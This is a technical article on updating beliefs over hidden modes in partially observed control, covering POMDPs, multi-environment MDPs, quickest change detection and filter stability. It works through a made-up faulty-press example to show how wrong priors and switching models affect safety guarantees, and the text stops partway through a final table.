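# Updating beliefs over hidden environment modes in partially observed control, and robustness to wrong priors

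## Hidden modes, beliefs about them, and what a safety guarantee says

Control theory deals with choosing actions in a system that changes partly in response to them and partly by chance. Often the probabilities of these changes depend on something the controller cannot see, such as whether a machine has a cracked bearing or which of two kinds of card is more common in a deck. In the standard Bayesian treatment, the controller starts with a probability for each possibility, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and acts on the current ones. An engineer can use the same probabilities to calculate how likely an accident is, but any mistake in the inputs carries over into that calculation. Control theory, formal verification (the mathematical checking of a system against a specification) and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) all have results on how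 much damage such mistakes do.

A workshop press may be normal or faulty, and its operator cannot tell which without dismantling it. Each morning she can run it, inspect it for an hour, or replace the suspect part. A normal press occasionally makes a defective piece and a faulty one does so more often, so a defective piece is evidence of a fault but not proof. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates its theory with a similar machine-maintenance problem, in which the controller sees only outputs that depend probabilistically on the machine's internal condition.

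In general terms, the operator is the agent, and running, inspecting and replacing are her actions. The state is whatever changes from step to step and affects what comes next. She can see some of it, such as the number of orders waiting. A mode is one of a finite number of ways the environment can behave, here normal or faulty. The agent never sees the mode directly, but she receives observations, such as a good or defective piece.

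The agent needs three sets of probabilities to compute her belief, which is the current probability distribution over modes given everything she has observed and done. The prior gives the probability of each mode before the first observation, say 0.99 for normal and 0.01 for faulty. The switching model gives the probability of moving from one mode to another at each step. A normal press might become faulty with probability 0.001 a day, while a faulty one never returns to normal by itself. The observation model, also called the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each mode. For instance, a normal press might produce a defective piece one time in fifty, and a faulty press one time in five. A policy is a rule that maps the history of observations and actions, or the belief that summarises it, to an action.

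### Why the belief is enough

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent always knows the present state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent may not know the present state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation for each action and the state it leads to. This definition already covers a hidden mode, which can be treated as a part of the state that the agent does not see.

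An agent in a POMDP could base every action on its full history of observations and actions, but that history grows at each step. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, proved that the agent can act equally well using only the conditional distribution of the hidden state given that history. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, restates the argument for a finite set of states, working backwards from the last decision.

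When one action is left, its expected cost is the average of its costs over the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state given the record. Those probabilities are the belief, so two records that lead to the same belief also lead to the same best action and the same expected cost. One step earlier, the immediate expected cost of an action and the probabilities of the next observations again depend on the record only through the belief. The next belief follows by Bayes' rule from the current belief, the action and the observation. The total expected cost of each action therefore depends on the record only through the current belief, and the same reasoning carries back to the first step.

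Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, formally requires the summary to give the same probabilities as the full record, both for the present state and for the next observation after any action.

A cruder summary than the full belief is not enough in general. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four cells that can recognise only the goal, the third cell from the west. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. If it starts with equal probabilities for the other three cells, tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief in those cells becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The two most likely cells are on opposite sides of the goal. An agent that stored only a best guess would have to pick one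 of them and would have no record that the other was equally likely. The full belief also makes it possible to value information. Inspecting the press produces no pieces, but it changes the belief, and the POMDP measures the benefit of that change in the same units as the loss from the hour spent inspecting.

Åström's theorem converts a problem with a hidden state into one whose state, the belief, is visible, but there are infinitely many beliefs. Smallwood and Sondik showed that when finitely many decisions remain, the best achievable payoff is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. A complete plan specifies a response to every possible observation. Its expected payoff is the average of its payoffs in the separate states, weighted by the belief, so it traces a straight line (or a plane, with more states) as the belief varies. The best payoff at each belief is the height of the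 highest line there.

The theorem concerns expected total cost, which equals the probability of an accident if we assign a cost of 1 to the first accident and 0 to everything else. But Hauskrecht notes that beliefs over the present state are not sufficient when observations or actions take effect with a lag. More important here, Kaelbling and colleagues claim sufficiency for a "properly computed" belief, which means one computed from the right prior and the right model. An agent with the wrong prior or model can still compute a probability distribution and use it in a policy, but the theorem does not cover that case.

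### Modes that switch and modes that stay

A general POMDP lets any part of the state be hidden and change in any way. Two narrower models fit hidden modes more closely.

*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced the hidden-mode Markov decision process. Its motivating example is a lift system with morning-rush, evening-rush and quiet modes. The controller observes where the lifts are and which buttons people have pressed, but it can infer the traffic pattern only from the requests that come in. The model is a finite set of MDPs, one per mode, that share the same states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. The controller observes the state but not the mode, which evolves as a Markov chain, so the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one.

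One can always rewrite such a model as a POMDP by treating each pair of mode and visible state as one hidden state, but this uses more parameters than necessary. With N visible states, M modes and K actions, there are MN hidden states, and a general POMDP needs a separate probability for every move between them under every action, or M²N²K probabilities. In the hidden-mode model, the probability of a move is the chance that the mode changes from m to n times the chance that the visible state changes from s to s′ in mode m. The chance of a mode change does not depend on the visible state or the action, so the model needs only N²MK + M² probabilities.

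For the traffic-light problem that Choi and colleagues used as a test, with eight states, three modes and two actions, the hidden-mode model needs 393 numbers, compared with 1,152 for a general POMDP. When there are many more states than modes, the saving approaches a factor of M, the number of modes. The practical gains were larger. In their experiments, a learning algorithm built for the hidden-mode model improved substantially faster with more data than its general POMDP counterpart. It also handled problems with several hundred states and a few modes, which the general algorithm did not finish in reasonable time. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001), a later paper on finding policies, reports savings of several orders of magnitude in both memory and speed.

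This simplification depends on assuming that actions do not affect the mode, which may be false. The lift's responses do not cause the morning rush, but running a press hard may well crack its bearing. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that where actions affect the mode, an MDP should govern the switching instead of a Markov chain. They also assume that the number of modes is known. They do not require switching to be rare, although they expect it to be in most applications.

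In a multi-environment MDP, the mode never switches. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, define this model as a set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of these MDPs, called "environments" in this literature and "modes" here, is in force throughout, and the agent does not know which. Since the agent sees the state, its evidence about the mode consists of the state changes, and the transition probabilities also serve as the observation model. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, give the example of a deck with two copies of one card and one of another. A player draws with replacement as often as she likes and has to say which card is duplicated. Each draw shows card 1 with probability 2/3 in one environment and 1/3 in the other.

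Beliefs are easier to update when the mode is fixed. Raskin (2026) points out in his survey, *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, that an update then takes time proportional to the number of environments, rather than to the square of the number of states as in a general POMDP. Certainty is also permanent, so an agent that has correctly concluded that the deck favours card 1 never has reason to reconsider. This is no longer true if the mode can switch. Under the figures above, an operator who knows that the press is normal today must allow a probability of 0.001 that it is faulty tomorrow, before she has seen any of that day's pieces.

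### Average and every-mode guarantees

When the mode is unknown, "the probability of an accident is below 1%" can mean two different things. The figures in this example are invented and cover two ways of operating the press over a year. Inspections carry a small risk of their own and, for simplicity, the mode stays fixed.

| Policy | Accident probability if normal | Accident probability if faulty | Average under the prior (0.99, 0.01) | Worst mode |
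|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without inspecting | 0.1% | 50% | 0.60% | 50% |
| Inspect every morning | 0.7% | 1% | 0.70% | 1% |

An average guarantee bounds the fourth column. If $p_e$ is the accident probability in mode $e$ and $b(e)$ is the prior probability of that mode, it requires $\sum_e b(e)\,p_e \le \delta$ for some limit $\delta$. An every-mode guarantee bounds the last column and requires $p_e \le \delta$ for each $e$. With a limit of 1%, both policies meet the average guarantee, and running without inspection has the lower average accident probability, but only daily inspection meets the every-mode guarantee.

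Neither reading is right in general. An owner of a thousand presses, ten of them faulty, can expect about six accidents a year without inspections and about seven with them. If he cares only about the total, he should skip the inspections. But five of the six accidents would happen at the ten faulty presses, and a low average does little to protect the people who work there. Raskin and Sankur motivate the stricter demand with a medical guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. The treatment should work with high probability for a patient from either population, so good results in the larger group do not make up for failure in the smaller.

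The literature on multi-environment MDPs calls the average version the prior semantics and the every-mode version the universal semantics. It usually states both in terms of the probability of success, which is one minus the probability of an accident. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025), for example, studies the problem of finding a single strategy whose success probability reaches a given threshold in every environment. Raskin explains that a multi-environment MDP with a prior is a POMDP, while under the universal semantics it becomes a game against an adversary who secretly chooses the environment once, at the start. The game has no given prior from which to start a belief, so Åström's theorem does not apply as it stands.

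An every-mode guarantee implies the average guarantee with the same limit, whatever the prior. Conversely, an average guarantee of $\delta$ implies only that $p_e \le \delta / b(e)$, because each term $b(e)\,p_e$ is at most the whole sum. Bordais and Raskin use this step to show that the two versions agree when the required success probability is exactly one and the prior gives every environment some weight. When the required probability is below one, the bound gives good protection in probable modes but little in improbable ones. For example, a 1% average limit keeps $p_e$ to at most 2% in a mode with prior probability 0.5, but in a mode with prior probability 0.01 the bound is 100%, so it gives no protection.

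### Four kinds of error, and a measure of their size

A prior or model is misspecified if it differs from the one that generates the observations. This can happen in four places for an agent with hidden modes.

1. The prior. The operator starts with a probability of 0.01 for a fault, although one press in ten of this make arrives faulty.
2. The switching model. She assumes that faults develop with probability 0.001 a day when the true figure is ten times higher, or she treats the mode as fixed when it can change.
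3. The observation model. She expects a faulty press to turn out a defective piece one time in five, and it does so one time in twenty.
4. The list of modes. The press has a third condition, a loose guard, which leaves the pieces perfect and endangers her hand, and she has never considered it.

The borders between these depend partly on how the model is written. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) lets the transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards and initial state distribution all differ between environments. An engineer who is unsure of a gauge can then list "faulty press, good gauge" and "faulty press, bad gauge" as separate modes, which turns doubt about the observation model into doubt about which mode holds. Similarly, leaving a mode off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which puts it outside the prior's support, the set of modes to which the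 prior gives more than zero probability.

To say how wrong a prior is, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(b,b') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e |b(e)-b'(e)|.$$

If the operator's prior is (0.99, 0.01) and the true proportions are (0.90, 0.10), the two probabilities differ by 0.09 each, and the total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.09. In general, this distance equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of modes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions whose supports have no mode in common. Some papers omit the factor of one half, which doubles every distance. The same measure can compare observation models, using the distributions of observations in each mode, and switching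 models, using the distributions of the next mode.

Total variation treats a difference of 0.01 the same wherever it occurs. The priors (0.50, 0.50) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.01 apart, and so are (0.99, 0.01) and (1, 0), but of these four only (1, 0) rules out a fault.

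## The belief update worked through in a two-mode example

An agent revises its belief once per observation, in two steps. It first allows for the chance that the mode has changed since the last observation, and then takes account of the new one. Write $b(e)$ for the current probability of mode $e$, $M(e,e')$ for the probability in the switching model that mode $e$ gives way to mode $e'$, and $O_e(o)$ for the probability of observation $o$ in mode $e$. The prediction and the correction are

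$$\bar b(e')=\sum_e b(e)\,M(e,e'),\qquad b_{\text{new}}(e')=\frac{\bar b(e')\,O_{e'}(o)}{\sum_f \bar b(f)\,O_f(o)}.$$

The denominator is the probability the agent assigned to the observation before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the mode is fixed, the prediction step does not change the probabilities.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the two-mode version for a fault that can start at any step with probability $\rho$ and then stays. If $p$ is the current belief in the fault, the prediction is $\bar p=p+(1-p)\rho$. The correction is

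$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{\bar p\,L}{\bar p\,L+(1-\bar p)},$$

where the likelihood ratio $L$ is the probability of the observation in the faulty mode divided by its probability in the normal mode. With the press operator's earlier figures, her belief of 0.01 in a fault rises overnight to 0.01099. A defective piece has a likelihood ratio of 10, and one such piece raises her belief to 0.10.

### Odds and log-odds

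The correction is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ between the probabilities of the two modes. The denominator cancels, so each observation multiplies the odds by $L$. Bordais and Raskin work through an update for their card game, in which the player starts with probability 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1, that card 2 is the duplicated one. A draw of card 2 is twice as likely if card 2 is duplicated, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the belief becomes 6/7. A draw of card 1 would have halved the odds to 3 to 2, a belief of 3/5.

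Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On a fixed mode, the log-odds after $n$ observations are

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log L_k .$$

The prior is one term in this sum and counts like any other piece of evidence. The order of the observations doesn't matter. If two agents start with different priors and see the same observations, their log-odds always differ by the same amount, although the gap between their probabilities shrinks as both approach 0 or 1.

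Switching breaks the simple sum. For a fault that starts with probability $\rho$ per step, the odds $\Lambda$ change according to

$$\Lambda_{\text{new}}=\frac{\Lambda+\rho}{1-\rho}\,L .$$

The added $\rho$ hardly matters when the odds are near 1, but it dominates when they are close to zero.

### A wrong prior on a fixed mode

Suppose an automatic controller runs a press and reads a vibration alarm after every cycle. The alarm sounds with probability 0.2 if the press is normal and 0.8 if it is faulty. Each cycle on a faulty press carries a 1% risk of an accident, and a normal press carries none. Once the controller believes the probability of a fault is at least 0.5, it shuts the press down permanently, which removes the accident risk. The example is made up, and all its results are calculated directly.

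Stopping at a threshold is a reasonable rule. Veeravalli and Banerjee present a theorem of Shiryaev's for the case where a fault is equally likely to start at each step. Under this theorem, stopping as soon as the belief reaches a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay among all rules with a given probability of stopping too early. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a designer who feared accidents might set it much lower.

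For now the mode is fixed. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 4, and a quiet reading divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on the prior and the number of net alarms, which is the number of alarms minus the number of quiet readings. A controller with a prior of 0.1 starts with odds of 1 to 9. One net alarm raises the odds to 4/9, a belief still below one half, and two raise them to 16/9, a belief of 0.64. With a prior of 0.001, the odds start at 1 to 999, and it takes five net alarms to raise them to 1,024/999, a belief just over one half.

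On a faulty press, the net alarm count rises by one with probability 0.8 and falls by one with probability 0.2, so it grows by 0.6 per cycle on average. By Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also use, the average total gain at stopping equals the average gain per cycle times the average number of cycles. With the prior of 0.1, the controller needs a net count of 2, which takes 2/0.6, or about 3.3, cycles on average. With the prior of 0.001, it needs a net count of 5, which takes 5/0.6, or about 8.3, cycles.

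The accident probability needs a little more work, because unlucky alarm readings can make the delay much longer than average. If the controller stops after $N$ cycles, the chance of no accident is $0.99^N$, so the accident probability is one minus the average of $0.99^N$. The average of $t^N$, as a function of $t$, is the probability generating function of $N$. Flynn and Pilyugin (2021), in *First Passage with Restart in Discrete Time*, use the same kind of function for a random walk that may restart before it reaches its target. If the chance of a restart is constant per step, and a restart takes precedence over reaching the target on the same step, their formula for the average search time depends on the generating function at one minus that chance. Here an accident takes the place of the restart, and it counts even if it happens on the cycle that triggers the shutdown.

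Let $\varphi(t)$ be the generating function for the time needed to gain one net alarm, with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$. If the first reading is an alarm, the count has risen after one step. If it is quiet, the count has fallen by one and now has to climb two levels, which takes two independent climbs of one level each. Hence

$$\varphi=pt+qt\,\varphi^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi(t)=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4pqt^2}}{2qt}.$$

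The other root of the quadratic grows without limit as $t$ goes to zero, which a generating function cannot do. A gain of $d$ net alarms takes $d$ independent climbs, so its generating function is $\varphi(t)^d$, as Bruss and Paindaveine (2025), in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, also derive. At $t=0.99$ the formula gives $\varphi=0.9835$. The accident probability on a faulty press is then $1-0.9835^2$, or 3.3%, with the prior of 0.1, and $1-0.9835^5$, or 8.0%, with the prior of 0.001. (If the cycle that triggers the shutdown carried no risk, the figures would be 2.3% and 7.0%.)

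A lower prior also makes it less likely that false alarms will cause the controller to shut down a normal press. The chance of reaching a given number of net alarms comes from the gambler's ruin problem. In lecture notes from Columbia University, a gambler who wins each round with probability $p$ and loses with a smaller probability $q$ has a chance of $1-(q/p)^i$ of never losing all of an initial stake of $i$. On a normal press, quiet readings count as wins and alarms as losses, so the chance of ever reaching $d$ net alarms is $(1/4)^d$.

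| Prior for a fault | Net alarms needed | Mean cycles to shutdown, if faulty | Accident probability, if faulty | Chance of ever shutting down, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.4% | 0.39% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 8.3 | 8.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 16.7 | 15.3% | 0.0001% |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the error in the prior. Five net alarms multiply the odds by about a thousand, so a prior a thousand times lower requires five more alarms, and the delay with a prior of one in a million is only twice the delay with one in a thousand. The delay also changes in steps. Any prior between 0.059 and 0.2 requires two net alarms, so a controller that uses 0.06 when the true value is 0.19 acts just as it would with the correct prior.

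The designer's calculation of overall risk is much more sensitive to the prior. Suppose she uses a prior of 0.001 when one press in ten is faulty. She multiplies the accident probability on a faulty press by her prior and gets an overall risk of 0.001 × 0.080, or 0.00008. The actual risk is 0.1 × 0.080, or 0.0080, a hundred times as much. If the limit were one accident in a thousand presses, she would approve a design whose actual risk is eight times the limit.

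Most of this gap arises because the designer gave the faulty mode the wrong weight when averaging the risk. With the right prior, the controller would also have stopped sooner and the overall risk would have been 0.0033, so the extra delay accounts for a factor of about 2.4. The 8.0% risk for a faulty press does not depend on how common faults are, so if the designer had reported it instead of the average, her figure would have been correct despite her wrong prior.

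Setting the prior probability of a fault too high is less harmful to operators but costs more money. If one press in a thousand is faulty and the prior is 0.1, the controller would needlessly shut down about 62 of the 999 normal presses, compared with about one under the correct prior.

### A controller that assumes the mode never changes

Now suppose the press starts normal and develops a fault later, while the controller still treats the mode as fixed. In 100 normal cycles, the alarm typically sounds 20 times and stays quiet 80 times. The net alarm count is then −60, and with a prior of 0.1, the belief in a fault has fallen to about $10^{-37}$.

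When the fault arrives, the count needs about 60 net alarms to climb back, plus the two that the prior of 0.1 required from the start. At 0.6 net alarms per cycle, this takes about 100 cycles, and by the formula above, the probability of an accident during that time is 64%. It would have been 3.3% if the press had been faulty from the first day. The initial prior now makes little difference. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the controller needs 65 net alarms and the accident probability is 66%.

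The alarm is equally reliable in both modes, so the delay is about as long as the normal period before the fault. After 1,000 good cycles, the controller would need about 1,000 bad ones. A technician who saw sixteen alarms in the last twenty readings would suspect at once that something had changed. But the controller assumes the mode is fixed, so the order of the readings doesn't affect its belief, and it treats the recent alarms as a long run of false alarms on a normal press.

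Assuming even a small chance of change prevents this. In the odds recursion with switching, the prediction step raises the odds to at least $\rho/(1-\rho)$ before every reading. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives the corresponding log-odds rule for two modes that can switch in either direction with probability $H$ per step. When $H$ is zero, the rule simply adds each reading's log-likelihood ratio to the previous log-odds. Otherwise, the log-odds carried over from one step to the next stay within $\pm\log((1-H)/H)$. When $H$ is one half, the past has no influence. The press has only the lower limit, because a faulty press never returns to normal by itself.

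If the controller assumes a 1% chance of a fault per cycle, its belief in a fault can never fall far below 1%. A long run of quiet readings lowers the odds to 0.0034, where the 1% added at each prediction balances the division by 4 at each quiet reading. At most four alarms in a row then raise the belief above one half, whatever the earlier readings were. After even one quiet reading, three alarms in a row are enough. If a fault arrives while the belief is at its minimum, the controller shuts the press down after about 4.5 cycles on average, with an accident probability of about 4.4%.

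The assumed rate does not have to be accurate to provide most of this benefit. A controller that assumed one chance in a million per cycle would need ten alarms in a row after any length of normal running, which is slow but much better than 62 net alarms. The prediction step also reduces the effect of a wrong prior. With a 1% assumed rate, controllers that start from beliefs of 10% and 0.1% reach 0.35% and 0.34% after five quiet readings. Theorems on filter stability address how generally this happens.

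### An assumed rate that is too high

The same floor makes false alarms more likely. With an assumed rate of 10% per cycle, the odds of a fault never settle below 0.038. From there, two alarms within any three consecutive readings are enough to shut the press down. On a normal press, this happens after about 19 cycles on average.

| Assumed chance of a fault per cycle | What leads to a shutdown | Mean cycles to notice a fault | Accident probability after the fault | Mean cycles to a false shutdown, if the press stays normal |
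|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after 100 typical normal cycles | 62 net alarms | 103 | 64% | almost always never |
| 1% | three alarms in a row, or a longer mixed run | 4.5 | 4.4% | about 135 |
| 10% | two alarms in three readings | 2.6 | 2.5% | about 19 |

Raising the assumed rate from 1% to 10% shortens the delay by two cycles but makes false shutdowns seven times as frequent. Above 15%, a single alarm is enough to shut the press down, and a normal press produces one every five cycles. Above 60%, the controller would shut the press down without any alarm. More generally, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe how, when the assumed rate carries more information about the change than the observations do, the rule comes close to stopping at a time fixed in advance.

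A wrong rate also invalidates the designer's guarantee against false shutdowns, because the guarantee requires the controller's belief to be a correct probability. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the standard argument. If the controller stops only when its belief in a fault is at least $b$, then the probability that there is no fault when it stops is at most $1-b$. With a threshold of one half, at most half of all presses should shut down before their first fault. When the true rate is 1% per cycle and the controller assumes 1%, about 42% do. If the controller assumes 10% instead, the designer calculates about 30%, but the actual figure is 84%.

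Much of this damage comes from keeping the threshold at one half. Halme and Koivunen compared detection rules in a simulation where the mean of a noisy signal rose from 0 to 0.5. Two of the rules were belief thresholds with assumed change rates of 1/1000 and 1/50. They adjusted every threshold so that the average time to a false alarm was 1,000 readings when no change occurred. The two rules then had similar detection delays, even though their assumed rates differed twentyfold. They point out that a guarantee on the average time to a false alarm holds no matter when the change happens, whereas the probability of a false alarm depends on the assumed distribution of the change time. A designer who can test the controller on normal presses can therefore correct for a poor guess about the rate by moving the threshold. To do this, she still needs either a correct observation model for normal presses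 or a supply of presses she knows are normal.

The same simulation included the cumulative sum (CuSum) procedure, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial quality control and which assumes no switching rate. It adds up log-likelihood ratios as in the fixed-mode formula but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. On the press, this means counting net alarms and never letting the count go below zero, so 100 good cycles don't build up a negative total that later alarms must first cancel. CuSum's worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the very start, was the shortest of the rules compared. The belief-based rules were faster for later changes. A designer who would rather not guess a switching rate can therefore use CuSum, but still has to choose a threshold.

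People also find switching rates hard to estimate. In one experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants judged which of two sources had produced each of a series of points, and the rate of switching changed between blocks without warning. The rates implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates, so the participants adapted, but imperfectly.

### A prior of exactly zero

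If the mode is fixed, a controller that starts with a belief of exactly zero in a fault keeps that belief whatever the alarm does, because multiplying zero by 4 gives zero. It therefore never shuts down a faulty press, and the probability of an accident reaches 63% after 100 cycles and exceeds 99% after 500. Ten net alarms are enough to offset a prior of one in a million, and some finite number can offset any positive prior. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' name for the advice to avoid priors of zero and one, except for logical truths and falsehoods.

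The update in Bordais and Raskin's paper has the same property, because each mode's new probability is its old one times a factor. If an observation has probability zero in every mode the agent still considers possible, the denominator is zero, and their definition lets the new belief be any distribution. In an application, such an observation would be clear evidence that the prior or the model is wrong, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine the next belief. This never happens on the press, because both readings are possible in both modes, so the controller keeps attributing each alarm to chance.

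A belief of zero does not stay at zero if the assumed switching model allows the excluded mode to arise. Veeravalli and Banerjee start their recursion from a belief of zero, and the first prediction step raises it to $\rho$. With a 1% switching rate, a controller that begins certain that the press is normal will still shut it down after four alarms in a row.

A belief can also become zero through rounding. The smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about $5\times10^{-324}$. If a fixed-mode controller stores its belief as a probability, the belief reaches that limit after roughly 900 normal cycles, and the computer then rounds it to exactly zero, even if the prior was sound. Storing the log-odds avoids this, although the enormous delay remains. A mode that the designer left off the list is a harder problem, because it has no probability to update.

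### How far the numbers carry over

A wrong prior does more harm when observations are less informative, so the sizes above depend heavily on the alarm. If it sounded with probability 0.4 on a normal press and 0.6 on a faulty one, each reading would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5. With a fixed mode, a prior of 0.1 would then require 6 net alarms and a prior of 0.001 would require 18. The mean delays would be 30 and 90 cycles, and the accident probabilities on a faulty press would be 24% and 56%.

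The logarithmic pattern holds more generally than the individual numbers. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a signal with normally distributed noise whose mean rose from 0 to 1, with a 1% chance of change per step. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999, which makes the required odds ten times higher, increased the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 readings. A further hundredfold increase in the odds raised it to 27.6. Each factor of ten added between four and five readings, close to what their formula for small false-alarm probabilities predicts. They varied the threshold rather than the prior, but when the mode is fixed, only the log-odds distance between the two matters.

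The press example disproves the general claim that enough evidence always corrects a belief promptly when the prior is positive and the sensor is perfectly known. A wrong switching model can delay the correction for as long as the press has been running well. The example cannot establish that errors in the prior fade in all models of some broad class. It has only two modes, its readings are independent given the mode, and the controller's actions do not affect those readings until it shuts down. In many problems, the agent's actions also determine what it observes, and a cautious agent may never collect the evidence that would correct its belief.

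## Theorems on when observations correct a wrong prior

In the press example, a wrong prior usually lost its influence after a few readings. Theorems on filter stability give general conditions under which this happens. ("Filter" is the engineering term for the belief update.) The definition of stability compares two agents that use the same switching and observation models and see the same observations. One starts from the correct prior and the other from a wrong one. The filter is stable if the distance between their beliefs tends to zero, so that the second agent's belief approaches the correct one.

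These theorems assume that only the prior is wrong. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) distinguishes them from robustness results, in which the switching or observation model is also wrong.

A filter can be stable without identifying the current mode. Suppose a fault in the press has a 10% chance per cycle of appearing when absent and of clearing when present, and the alarm is broken. Every belief then drifts towards one half. Two controllers with different priors soon reach nearly the same belief, but that belief doesn't indicate whether the press is faulty.

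*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) describes two mechanisms that produce stability. The effect of the hidden process's starting state may fade over time, as with the broken alarm, or the observations may reveal enough about the hidden state for any agent to track it. A mode that never changes stays in its starting state, so only the observations can correct a wrong prior about it.

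### Why the wrong prior must not exclude the truth

Nearly all these theorems require the wrong prior to give positive probability to every mode that has positive probability under the true prior. In technical terms, the true prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the wrong one. The wrong prior may also give positive probability to modes that never occur. The condition depends little on the total variation distance between the priors. If the true prior is (0.99, 0.01), then (0.01, 0.99) satisfies the condition, but (1, 0) does not, even though it is much closer to the true prior.

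If the condition fails, the update may have to divide by zero. *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case* (Chigansky and Liptser, 2004) therefore imposes the condition before defining the wrong belief.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a sufficient condition for two agents' predictions to merge in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If the first agent's probability distribution over whole sequences of observations is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, their predictions of the future merge on almost every sequence that the first agent's distribution generates.

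For a finite list of fixed modes, a short argument shows why. Suppose the wrong prior gives the true mode probability $w$. The agent's model then gives every record of observations at least $w$ times its true probability, however long the record. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore never exceeds $\log(1/w)$. This logarithm is also a sum with one term per observation, and on average each term is at least twice the squared total variation distance between the true probabilities of the next observation and the agent's prediction. Adding up over all time gives

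$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{prediction error at step } n)^2\big]\le \tfrac12\log(1/w).$$

For a faulty press and a prior of 0.001, the right-hand side is 3.45. The root-mean-square error in the predicted alarm probability can therefore exceed 0.1 on at most 345 cycles, even if the controller runs forever.

The argument holds even when the observations are uninformative, but it covers only predictions of what the agent will observe. An agent can predict its observations perfectly and still be wrong about the mode. Results on filter stability need further assumptions to show that good predictions lead to good beliefs. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) makes the same distinction for a noisy signal, where estimates of the observed quantity are stable for any hidden process but estimates of the rest of the state may not be.

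### When the hidden process forgets its start

McDonald and Yüksel give a simple numerical test for stability based on the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a probability matrix overlap. The overlap between two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries. The coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two rows. It is 1 if all the rows are identical and 0 if at least one pair of rows has no outcome in common.

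Each row of the switching model $M$ gives the probabilities of the next mode given the current mode. With a 10% chance of a switch each way, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the coefficient $D(M)$ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Each row of the observation model $O$ gives the probabilities of the readings in one mode. The press alarm has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so $D(O)$ is 0.4.

The prediction step never increases the total variation distance between two beliefs. It multiplies that distance by at most $1-D(M)$, because the overlapping part of the rows of $M$ contributes the same probability to each next mode whatever the current mode.

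The Bayes correction can increase the distance between the true and wrong beliefs. McDonald and Yüksel give an example with three states, a true prior of (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and a wrong prior of (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). The total variation distance is 0.15 before the observation and averages 0.186 after it, an increase of about 24%. (They omit the factor of one half, so they report 0.3 and 0.3728.) The largest increase comes from an observation that is impossible in the third state. Both posteriors then put all their probability on the first two states, and the wrong prior's odds of the first state against the second are four times the true prior's. The probability of the first state becomes 0.19 under the true prior and 0.48 under the wrong one.

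On average, the correction multiplies the distance by at most $2-D(O)$. This factor combines two errors. The agent with the wrong prior weights the likelihoods by the wrong probabilities, which contributes at most the original distance. It also divides by the wrong total probability for the observation, which contributes at most $1-D(O)$ times that distance. Together, the two steps multiply the expected distance by at most

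$$\alpha=(1-D(M))\,(2-D(O)).$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the filter is exponentially stable, meaning the expected distance after $n$ observations shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^n$. If $D(M)$ is above one half, the filter is exponentially stable for any sensor.

The next table applies the test to variants of the press, with the same switching probability in both directions.

| Switching probability per cycle | Alarm probability, normal / faulty | $\alpha$ | Result of the test |
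|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.28 | no verdict |
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.96 | stable |
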